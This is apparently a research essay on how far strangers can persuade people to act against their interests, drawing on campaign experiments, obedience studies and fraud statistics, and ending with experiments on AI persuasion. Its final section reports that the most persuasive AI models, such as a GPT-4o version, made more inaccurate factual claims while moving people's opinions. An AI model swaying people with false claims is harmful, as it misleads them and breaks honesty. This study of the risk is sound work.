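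Coppock and his co-authors found little sign that the small average hid large effects on certain people or large effects of certain advertisements. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and for praise, and whether or not the race in a state was close. These comparisons can't rule out every hidden effect, though. If an advertisement won over three people in a hundred and put off two others, and the researchers had recorded nothing that set those people apart, it would look as if it had persuaded one person in a hundred.

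Survey participants might also behave differently from people at home. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements during a real campaign by comparing votes in neighbourhoods that received them with votes in those that did not. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and the researchers measured a small effect fairly precisely. They cite an earlier study by Spenkuch and colleagues as an exception to the general finding that political messages do little in general elections.

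Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed a full archive of 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because the archive was complete, the results don't depend on which experiments someone chose to publish. The effects were small, but some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, and common theories about persuasion didn't help much to predict which. A campaign that tests many versions can therefore do better than one that relies on expert judgement.

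Testing can also show a campaign which voters to approach. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than it would have with polling and intuition. That is far above the average for general elections. But their evidence on late, targeted canvassing comes from following voters over time without random assignment. In the main paper, they warn that these effects could be flukes.

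### Hitler's speeches

Hitler's rise is perhaps the best-known example of the power people think a gifted speaker has over a crowd. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932. Between March 1927 and March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million.

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) investigated whether the Nazi Party gained more votes in the places where Hitler spoke. They couldn't simply compare these places with the rest of Germany, because he tended to choose places with many voters and, once he began to travel by plane, places near an airfield. So they matched each county within ten kilometres of a speech with a county further away that had seemed about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote had changed in each since the previous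 election.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's appearances were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of all eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically significant. The estimate was negative between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains. The one clear gain came in the presidential run-off in April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler lost, but according to IFLScience he gained one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies.

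The study measured votes in whole counties, so it can't show how a speech affected the people who heard it. If a tenth of a county's voters went to a rally and the speech persuaded a tenth of them, the Nazi vote would rise by only one percentage point, which this method could easily miss. So Hitler may have been quite persuasive in person, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that his speeches took the party from 3% to 37% of the vote. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and the lack of support for democracy.

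They also found that turnout between 1928 and 1930 fell by 2.4 percentage points in places he visited, compared with similar places he didn't. The Communists seem to have lost votes as a result. The researchers suspect that Nazi violence frightened opponents into staying at home. If so, the visits changed how people behaved through coercion rather than persuasion.

### When propaganda did work

Radio had a clearer effect. Selb and Munzert describe a 2015 study by Maja Adena and colleagues, who estimated how well people in different parts of Germany could receive radio signals. Before Hitler came to power in 1933, broadcasts largely supported the government and opposed the Nazis, and the Nazis did worse in places with more exposure to radio. Soon after he came to power and the Nazis took control of the stations, they did better in such places.

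This is good evidence that propaganda can change how people vote. It worked for both sides, in each case when they controlled the radio and their opponents had little chance to reply on it. Hitler's speeches before 1933 had no such advantage. By the March 1933 election, his government was also repressing its opponents, so radio was not the only pressure on voters, but repression would explain the result only if it was harsher where reception was better.

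Many listeners would also have relied on the radio station for years for news and entertainment, so whoever took it over would have inherited some of their trust. They heard it repeatedly, too. The radio study therefore doesn't contradict a claim about short exchanges with strangers.

Even a government that controls the media can lose its audience's trust. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that during the Second World War German officials knew they could no longer get Germans to believe their propaganda, so they tried to make them distrust the BBC as well. He mentions this only in passing and offers no measurements. If he is right, controlling the news works best before people have had much chance to compare it with their own experience.

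### A ten-minute conversation that changed attitudes

Kalla and Broockman, who found that campaign contact does so little to change people's minds, also produced the strongest field evidence that strangers can change them. In 2014 *Science* published a study in which a short conversation seemed to have a lasting effect on opinions of gay marriage. Kalla and Broockman tried to repeat it and found problems with the data. The journal retracted the study after its first author admitted to falsifying some of the details (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

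Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which 56 canvassers had conversations of about ten minutes with 501 voters in South Florida. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell, on average, between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and it remained higher after voters heard arguments against the law.

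The Los Angeles LGBT Center, which conducted the canvassing according to Chipman (2016), had developed an unusual way of talking to voters. Canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, listened without criticising their opinions, and then encouraged them to see a connection between that experience and what transgender people go through. Inverse's *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry* describes the canvasser as helping to put the lesson of the voter's own story in a new context.

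In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven places. In one, canvassers used only arguments when they talked to some voters about unauthorised immigrants, and this had no detectable effect on the voters' attitudes. Other voters had the same conversation with an exchange of personal stories added, and their attitudes changed for at least four months. But the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. The result supports the method but suggests that its effects are likely to be smaller than those in Florida.

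These experiments contradict the claim that a stranger can't change anyone's attitudes in a short exchange. They also complicate Mercier's view that good arguments are the best way for a stranger to persuade people. His evidence comes largely from logical problems, but whether to welcome immigrants depends partly on a person's values, and arguments about values are much harder to check.

They are less of a problem for the claim about actions that require sacrifice. A voter who comes to support a law against discrimination gives up very little even if she is mistaken. She also didn't have to trust the stranger much, because the main evidence was her own memory of how other people had treated her. Even a vigilant listener has no reason to doubt such a memory just because a stranger asked about it.

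Still, people can draw the wrong lesson from an accurate memory. Someone who wanted your savings could ask about a time when your bank let you down, listen sympathetically, and then suggest that your money would be safer elsewhere. I don't know of any field experiment that has tested the method on a request like this, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

### Whether small effects are evidence of vigilance

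Campaigns persuade few voters. This could be because voters are good at resisting persuasion, as people who cite campaign research in support of the evolutionary argument conclude, but several other things could also produce such small effects.

*Inattention* is the simplest explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the failure of leaflets and letters. It can't account for the canvassing results, because canvassers spoke to voters face to face, or for the survey experiments, because nearly everyone remembered the advertisement.

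*Opposing messages* could cancel each other out, leaving vote totals almost unchanged even if each party persuaded many people. Any effect of the contact should still show up in an experiment as a difference between the contacted voters and the control group, because the rival campaign doesn't know who is in which group and so can't reply only to the contacted voters. But hearing both sides may make each voter harder to persuade, because a new message then adds little to what she knows.

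Different voters can also react to the same message in opposite ways. In North Carolina, Working America left leaflets linking the Republican governor to an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The leaflets seemed to make Black voters more favourable to his Democratic opponent and white voters less favourable. An average across all voters would have hidden both reactions. Working America noticed the difference and removed many white voters from its list.

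*Saturation* would mean that the first few leaflets worked but the hundredth does nothing. Kalla and Broockman think this is unlikely for canvassing, because the vast majority of voters they studied had received no other persuasive visit. But their experiments measured the effect of only one contact, and many contacts could each have an effect too small to detect yet add up to a meaningful one.

Impersonal delivery doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Late in a general election, impersonal contact such as letters and advertisements had an average effect of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.58 for personal contact. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

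The remaining explanation, that party already settles voters' opinions, seems to account for most of the pattern. It explains why the same canvassers succeeded in a primary and failed in a general election, and why early gains faded. Voters could be checking the plausibility of what they hear. But the effect would be just as small if party loyalty made them ignore good reasons to change their minds.

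A more basic problem with using elections as evidence about high-stakes actions is that one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who believes a false claim about a candidate hardly ever suffers for it. Under the threshold rule, she has little to lose and doesn't need to be especially careful. Fear of the consequences of a mistake is therefore unlikely to be what makes her hard to persuade.

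Most voters have had years to form an opinion of the main parties, so a stranger might fail to change someone's vote and still easily persuade her of a story about her bank. Because the two cases differ in more than their stakes, strangers' failure to persuade people when nothing is at stake doesn't imply that they do even worse when a great deal is. Philadelphia, where canvassers won over about one voter in nine, is a better guide to the bank case than the general election in Ohio.

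### Whether scarce conversation time explains the results

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes cites the small effects of canvassing as a reason to doubt that short conversations can change political beliefs. She adds that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that she would expect more to switch if brief exposure to the right message could persuade them.

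But Barnes also thinks past campaigns may be a poor guide to AI's influence, because they had so little time to talk to each person. Campaigns have to pay or recruit canvassers, who can each hold only one conversation at a time, so they reach most voters through messages that are the same for everyone. If AI systems made personal conversation cheap, she suggests, their influence might be closer to that of an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

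The comparison with a spouse is about prolonged contact. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for the small effects of single conversations, because Working America's canvassers talked to people individually and their conversations just before a general election still had little effect. Lowering the cost of such conversations would increase their number without making each one more persuasive. Ten million of them would gain about 58,000 votes if the average in the table is right, though the confidence interval runs from a loss of 50,000 to a gain of 166,000.

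The low cost of AI conversation could make a bigger difference by letting AI systems practise more. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI system, which its developers could use to train it to persuade. No canvassing organisation could test its scripts in that many conversations.

The advertising experiments give a rough idea of what so much testing might achieve. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the effects of presidential advertisements on voting intentions had an average of 0.7 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand advertisements would win over about seven people in a hundred, ten times the average and enough to swing most close elections if it lasted. This estimate is generous because the data are also compatible with no real variation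 between advertisements, and because finding the best of a thousand would take an enormous number of participants. The effects of conversations might vary more than those of thirty-second films, since a speaker can respond to each objection. Experiments that compare AI systems with professional canvassers can test whether responding in this way helps.

Unlike fraudsters, canvassers also disclose which organisation they come from and which candidate they support, so a voter who dislikes either can discount what they say.

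## When strangers get people to act quickly: requests, authority and fraud

People don't always act on a claim they believe, and they can do what a stranger asks without believing anything new. The best evidence about actions that require some sacrifice therefore comes from cases in which strangers asked people to act. Psychologists have studied how people respond to requests for small favours and to orders from supposed superiors, and government agencies collect reports of fraud.

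### Beliefs that people don't act on

Late in 2016, a rumour spread online that leading Democrats were running a child abuse ring from Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. When Public Policy Polling asked American voters about "Pizzagate" that December, 14% of Donald Trump's supporters said they thought Hillary Clinton was connected to the ring. About 63 million people had voted for Trump, so if the poll was roughly right, nearly nine million of them accepted the story. Most believers seem to have done nothing about it. Some sent the staff threats, and others gave the restaurant one-star reviews, a mild response if they thought people were abusing children there. One man drove from North Carolina with a rifle to free the children, fired it inside the restaurant, found no children and surrendered to the police.

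Dan Sperber's 1997 distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs could explain this. An *intuitive belief* is one that people use automatically when they reason and act. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that these beliefs usually come from perception or simple testimony. If his wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he behaves as if he had seen it. People can hold a *reflective belief* just as confidently, but it has little influence on what they do, sometimes because they don't know how to act on it. Many people's belief that space is curved is an example.

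Mercier compares two people who believe in a conspiracy. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is afraid for her job, so she keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously. Someone who thinks the CIA organised the September 11 attacks says so in public and doesn't seem to worry that such a ruthless organisation might kill him for it. In Pakistan, by contrast, where people know that the intelligence services commit crimes, nobody holds conferences to expose them.

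Ordinary caution doesn't explain why the Pizzagate believers did so little. By the threshold rule, someone who saw even a small chance that children were in danger should have called the police, because a call takes almost no effort. Some may have thought the police were protecting the ring, but then they should have been frightened. Mercier suggests that conspiracy theorists often want the status and sense of discovery that come from doing their own research, which they can get without acting on what they find.

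The distinction between reflective and intuitive beliefs is a little too convenient for anyone who thinks humans are hard to fool. When millions of people profess something absurd, a defender of this view can call the belief reflective and say that it doesn't count as gullibility. If a few of them act on it, the defender can say that those few believed it intuitively. To test the distinction, researchers would have to classify people's beliefs before seeing what they did. They could ask people how they came to believe the claim, whether it frightens them and whether they can say what follows from it. If the people classed as reflective believers later lost money or took risks for the belief about as often as the intuitive believers, the distinction would have failed.

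The parents who gave their autistic children painful, untested treatments are already a difficult case for Mercier's account. They got their theory about vaccines from other people and acted on it, with serious consequences. Mercier could reply that many of them had seen symptoms appear soon after a vaccination, which would make the belief partly intuitive. That may be true, but it is easy to come up with such an explanation after learning how people behaved.

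### Small favours

Acting without believing is much more common, because most requests don't require the other person to believe anything controversial. Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people underestimate by as much as half how likely others are to agree to a direct request. According to Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn* (2008), a summary from the business school where Flynn taught, participants asked strangers on a campus to lend them a phone, fill out a questionnaire or walk with them for at least two blocks towards the gym. They expected to approach 50% more people than they did. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity made the same mistake, and also underestimated the average donation by $17.

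Flynn and Lake think that people asking for help overlook how awkward it is to refuse, since someone who says no may look unkind to himself as well as to the other person. In their last study, participants wrongly expected to get more questionnaires filled out by handing people a flyer than by asking them outright. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) report in *Ask in Person* that at least 12 studies, in which participants approached more than 14,000 strangers in total, have found that people underestimate how likely others are to comply. Zhao and Epley add in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that this holds even for unethical requests, such as asking a stranger to vandalise a library book.

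These favours take little effort and carry little risk, so they don't contradict the evolutionary argument. Someone who lends a phone could lose it if the borrower ran off, but the owner is standing next to him. The results cast doubt on one reason people find the argument convincing, which is that they can't imagine giving in to a stranger themselves. People are very bad at predicting how others will respond to a request, and they may be no better at predicting their own responses.

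Strangers also lose much of this influence when they aren't physically present. Roghanizad and Bohns had 45 students each ask ten strangers to complete a 44-item personality questionnaire. Students who asked in person got an average of 7.15 people to agree, and those who asked by email got 0.21. Both groups had expected about five.

Many of the strangers may not have read the emails. In a second experiment, the researchers looked only at people who had already agreed to complete a questionnaire for a dollar, so those in the email group had at least opened the message. These people were then asked to proofread a document for nothing. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email, and those asked in person also trusted the requester more. The email figure comes from only 44 people, because the other 166 who were emailed never completed the first questionnaire. Still, the difference suggests that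 people find it much easier to refuse when nobody is waiting for an answer. A fraudster who works by email or text message therefore needs another way to pressure the target.

### Orders from an unknown doctor

Authority can create such pressure even over the telephone. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment with 22 nurses on night duty. A man who called himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the bottle gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. None of the nurses knew the caller, the drug was not on the hospital's approved list, and the rules forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them.

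Hofling's team also described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would have done. Only two of the 33 said they would have given the drug.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who obeyed the caller had noticed that the dose was too high according to the label but assumed that a doctor would know it was safe, while the others hadn't noticed.

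In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the result and got a very different one. Their caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to one another. Only two of the 18 were ready to give the drug as ordered. One explanation, reported by Simply Psychology, is that nurses who knew what an overdose would do could more easily justify refusing. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, emphasises the chance to discuss the order. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the 11 years between the studies.

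The nurses in 1977 had more reason to trust the caller than those in 1966, since they knew the doctor's name, but they obeyed him far less. Plausibility checking would explain this, because the 1977 nurses knew what a normal dose of Valium was, while the 1966 nurses knew about Astroten only from its label. A caller who makes claims about how banks protect an account exploits the same kind of ignorance.

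Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s give some idea of how much obedience depends on the role of the person giving orders. A scientist told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, as part of a study of learning. In the best-known version, 65% of participants continued to the highest voltage. The figure fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office building with no visible link to Yale, and to about 21% when the scientist gave his orders by telephone. When the scientist left the room and another apparent participant suggested raising the voltage, 20% continued to the highest level.

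An ordinary man with no special role thus had less than a third of the scientist's influence. Even that may overstate a true stranger's influence, because the man was continuing an experiment that a scientist had set up. Gina Perry and her colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2019 and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Some of those who continued may therefore have sensed that nobody was getting hurt.

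In both sets of experiments, someone else would have suffered most of the harm. A nurse who poisoned a patient could have lost her job, but the argument about harmful actions is mainly about people who damage their own interests.

### The police officer on the telephone

From the early 1990s until 2004, a man called fast-food restaurants across the United States, claiming to be a police officer. He would accuse a young employee of stealing and persuade the manager to search the employee. Andrew Wolfson, who investigated the calls for the Louisville *Courier-Journal* in 2005, reported about 70 cases in 30 states.

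The last was at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had taken a customer's purse, and claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. The assistant manager took the employee to a back office and made her undress. The call lasted more than three hours. After a cook refused to take part, the caller got the assistant manager's fiancé to sexually assault the employee. It ended when a maintenance man also refused and the assistant manager rang the restaurant's manager, who had not been speaking to the caller. The fiancé went to prison. Police arrested a man they suspected of making the call, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

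This case is harder for the evolutionary argument to explain than Hofling's. The employee suffered most, but the people who obeyed a stranger on the telephone also ruined their own lives by doing so. The search began early in the call, so the caller didn't need three hours to get someone to do something very harmful.

The success rate of these calls is less clear. Wolfson could count the restaurants where somebody obeyed, but managers who hung up had little reason to tell anyone. The rate would be about one in ten if the man made 700 calls, and about one in a hundred if he made 7,000. Even in Mount Washington, two people refused after hearing much the same story as the two who obeyed.

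The caller fit the definition of an unfamiliar party, because the assistant manager had never dealt with him and nobody she trusted had vouched for him. But he claimed to be a police officer, and his lie about the second telephone line made it sound as if her own boss was vouching for him. Limiting the claim to strangers who appear to be strangers would protect it but make it nearly useless, because anyone can say "I'm a police officer" in a few seconds.

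It seems better to count the caller as a stranger and accept that premise 4, the claim that present-day situations offer the right cues, failed. The assistant manager responded to signs of legitimate authority, which is usually sensible. In a small band, people would have known by sight nearly everyone who had authority over them, so a stranger could hardly have posed as one of them. Over the telephone, the assistant manager could detect almost nothing that would have given the caller away.

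### How much people lose to fraud

Fraud is the closest thing to a natural test of the argument, because the fraudster gains what his target loses and the loss can be very large. According to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, people submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion. Reported losses had risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people reported losing $100,000 or more. Fraudsters probably made more attempts and found easier ways to collect large sums, such as cryptocurrency, since Americans are unlikely to have become several times more gullible in five years.

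The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and $20.9 billion in losses. About 85% of the losses came from fraud, and the rest came from crimes such as data theft. We can't add these totals to the FTC's, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI.

Both totals leave out most victims. The FTC cites a 2021 study by Keith Anderson, which found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. Allowing for this, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a lower estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, $148.2 billion for 2025,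 which builds on the FBI's figures and is about seven times as high. The estimates differ mostly because of guesswork about people who never reported anything.

Some victims don't report a fraud because they haven't discovered it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being cheated. One was about to sell her house to invest another $500,000. An FBI agent who makes such a call has the same problem as an honest bank employee, because a fraudster could say exactly the same things.

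Neither agency knows how many people the fraudsters approached, which is the biggest gap for our purposes. A loss of $20 billion could come from a small number of very effective calls or an enormous number of messages that nearly everyone ignored. The figures show that some strangers get people to act against their own interests and how much money is lost, but not how hard it is to do.

### How few people answer a cold message

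To get a success rate, researchers have to count the failures too. In 2008, Chris Kanich and his colleagues did this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating a network of hijacked computers that was sending junk email. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases but took no money.

Over 26 days, the network sent almost 350 million of these emails, and 28 people tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails. But filters blocked roughly three quarters of the emails, so the rate among those that got through was about one in 3 million. About 10,500 people visited the site, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy. The last figure is the most informative about persuasion because it leaves out everyone who never saw the offer, though the people who clicked were probably already more interested than average.

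The experiment is old, and email filters and criminals' methods have changed since. The buyers may not have been victims, since most wanted a product for sexual performance and some real pharmacies that advertised this way did send pills. Even so, the experiment shows how little an unsupported message from a stranger can achieve. The network's owners could still make a profit because sending another million emails cost them almost nothing.

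Talking to the people who reply takes fraudsters much more effort than sending the first email. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this in 2012 to explain why so many fraudsters said they were from Nigeria, when most people already associated Nigeria with fraud. He argued that a more believable story would attract too many people who would reply, ask questions and then refuse to pay.

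Suppose each victim who pays loses $2,000 and it costs the fraudster $20 of his time to deal with each person who replies. Replying to people is worthwhile only if the share of them who eventually pay is greater than

20 / 2,000 = 1%.

If a scammer sends a million people a plausible message, perhaps 10,000 reply and 80 of them pay. He takes $160,000 but spends $200,000 on the conversations, so he loses $40,000. If he sends an absurd message instead, perhaps only 200 people reply and 40 pay. He takes $80,000 and spends $4,000, making a profit of $76,000. The absurd message helps him because it puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later.

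This explanation is a model, and Herley didn't have fraudsters' accounts to test it on. Some fraudsters may write implausible messages because they copy old ones or don't know how strange they sound. If he is right, fraudsters expect most people to resist and make money by finding the few who don't, so their success doesn't show that their method works on people in general. The explanation also depends on conversation taking a lot of time and effort. A fraudster who could automate his replies would have less reason to put anybody off, and could try a more believable story on everyone.

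### Borrowed roles and patient deceivers

Fraudsters can approach a target as strangers, pretend to be someone she already trusts, or spend weeks earning her trust. The table compares these three methods using the FBI's figures for 2025. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

| Type of fraud | Usual method | Complaints | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fee | Bare approach | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |
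| Lottery, sweepstakes or inheritance | Bare approach | 5,623 | $194 million | $34,500 |
| Government impersonation | Borrowed role | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Technical or customer support | Borrowed role | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance | Weeks of building trust | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment | Weeks of building trust | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |

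The FBI doesn't sort frauds by method, so the second column is only a rough guide. A fraudster who announces a lottery prize may keep inventing fees for months, and some investment frauds are over in a day. People who lose a lot are also more likely to complain. The FTC puts the average loss per person to investment fraud at just over $10,000, less than a tenth of the FBI figure, though the FTC's figure may be the median.

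Even so, advance-fee and lottery frauds together took only $350 million, while frauds that rely on a false role took more than eight times as much and those that rely on building trust took 27 times as much. If criminals could do nearly as well without a false role or built-up trust, it would be strange for them to go to so much more trouble. This evidence is indirect, because we don't know how many attempts of each kind they make, but it fits the idea that people are wary of someone who is obviously a stranger.

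Impersonation is the most serious problem for the argument, because it can be quick. The FTC received over a million reports of it in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Some of the costliest frauds begin with a fake security alert, often claiming to be from a bank, and the fraudster then persuades people to move their money to "protect" it (FTC, 2026). Victims' losses are often limited only by how much they have. Among fraudsters posing as businesses, those who pretended to be banks took the most.

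*Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, cites PYMNTS's own research, which found that nearly two thirds of victims send money within 24 hours. This is weak evidence, and a day leaves time for several calls. But if the figure is even roughly right, most victims send money without weeks of persuasion.

The bank caller succeeds partly by convincing his target that she is protecting her savings from a stranger, with her bank's help, when she is actually giving them to one. Sometimes the target doesn't know that she is moving money at all. In a related fraud, criminals pretend to be a bank's support staff to get control of someone's account. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about this fraud, with losses of about $76,500 per complaint. A customer who reads out a security code may think she is only proving who she is. Her action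 is costly, but she can't take extra care over it for that reason if she doesn't know that it is.

Impersonators can also exploit a victim's relationship with a particular person. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal typically breaks into or imitates the email account of someone the victim already deals with, such as a supplier or a lawyer, and sends new payment instructions. In one case from 2025, a couple buying a home wired over $449,000 after an email that seemed to come from their lawyers. They were expecting to pay about that much at about that time, so checking the email against what they knew would have made it seem more genuine. Such cases cost $3 billion in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint. The same trick works within families, as when a caller pretends to be a grandson who has been in an accident, and cloned voices make it more convincing.

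Investment fraud works more slowly. According to the FBI, criminals contact a target through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, move the conversation to a private messaging service and introduce her to a group of supposed experts. She invests through a fake website that shows a profit, which encourages her to invest more. When she tries to withdraw her money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Cryptocurrency investment fraud of this kind cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud. Organised gangs in south-east Asia run much of it, using victims of human trafficking to do the work.

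The people who run these frauds behave like the patient deceiver who tells the truth until the last step, except that they also invent the evidence, so each profit on the screen looks like another confirmed truth. The argument about short exchanges doesn't imply that people will resist this kind of fraud. The gangs' methods give the argument some support, because they wouldn't need to pay for weeks of friendly conversation, even with forced labour, if they could get the same money from a ten-minute call.

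That inference has a weakness, because the extra weeks may increase how much each victim pays without increasing the number of victims. Someone who could be talked out of $5,000 on the first day might lose $100,000 after two months of false profits. Some frauds also take very large sums without any friendship. In about 725 cases in 2025, criminals posing as officials or technical support staff got people to hand cash or precious metals to a courier, with an average loss of about $430,000. But few people keep that much at home, and turning savings into gold bars takes time, so most of those victims must have stayed under the criminals' influence for days, longer than a short exchange but much shorter than a courtship.

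### Rate and scale

A fraud can be very profitable even if almost nobody falls for it. Suppose a call centre gets 500,000 people to listen to its story about a threatened bank account. Each call lasts ten minutes, and one listener in a thousand pays an average of $10,000. The centre takes $5 million from 500 victims. If it pays its callers $5 an hour, each conversation costs about 83 cents and the wages come to about $417,000. The centre would cover those wages even if only one listener in 12,000 paid.

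So the existence of a large fraud industry is very weak evidence of how easily strangers can persuade people. A government trying to protect the public has good reason to worry about the 500 victims, but the 499,500 people who didn't pay matter more for judging whether a caller could talk one particular person, such as the engineer in charge of a power station, into a harmful action.

The risk to one person also depends on whether the same people give in every time. If everyone had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in to each call, a person who received 50 calls a year would have about a 5% chance of losing money in one year and a 39% chance over ten. If instead one person in a thousand always gave in and the rest never did, 99.9% of people would lose nothing over those ten years.

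Fraudsters act as if some people are consistently easier to cheat. The FBI reports that criminals approach people who have already lost money and offer to recover it for a fee, which suggests that past victims are more likely to pay than other people. Past victims may just be desperate, though, and even a careful person is sometimes tired or frightened. Circumstances can also make a false story more plausible. A caller who tells half a million people that someone has stolen their bank card will reach a few who lost one that morning.

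## Short conversations with AI systems

Experiments with AI systems can measure how often persuasion succeeds, because the researchers know how many people had each conversation and what all of them did next. Fraud figures can't, because they record what victims lost and leave out everyone who hung up. But researchers can ask people to risk very little, so the experiments give success rates only for small requests.

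Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), led three of the largest studies. One measured opinions on policy, another compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, and the petition study measured people's actions as well as their opinions.

### How far opinions move

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. A control group had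 no such conversation.

Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on the agreement scale towards the position the model argued for. People who had disagreed with it at the start moved an average of 15.2 points. These averages don't show how many people changed sides. An average of 9.4 could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in five moved 47 points and the rest didn't move.

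The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points. An August 2024 version, which the researchers think was the same size, moved them 8.6. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, so what a company does to a model after its initial training may matter more than the model's size.

A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's experiments were unusually large, so they could detect differences that other studies would miss. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the individual. In Hackenburg's experiments, giving the model personal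 information, such as someone's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points.

Voters' preferences between candidates moved less than opinions on policy. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 people talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. People in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

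The chatbot's effect was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly three times the effect of about 1.2 points for the advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because its figure covers only voters who leaned against the side it argued for, while the figure for advertisements covers everyone.

### Why the most persuasive models were less accurate

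Hackenburg's team gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to use *deep canvassing*, the exchange of personal stories that changed attitudes on doorsteps in Florida, worked less well than the basic ones, perhaps because a typed story from a machine isn't much like a conversation with somebody at your door.

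The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between the versions of the conversation they tested. They didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so models that made more claims may also have argued better in other ways.

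Another AI model with access to web search checked 466,769 of these claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the figure was lower for the more persuasive models and instructions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

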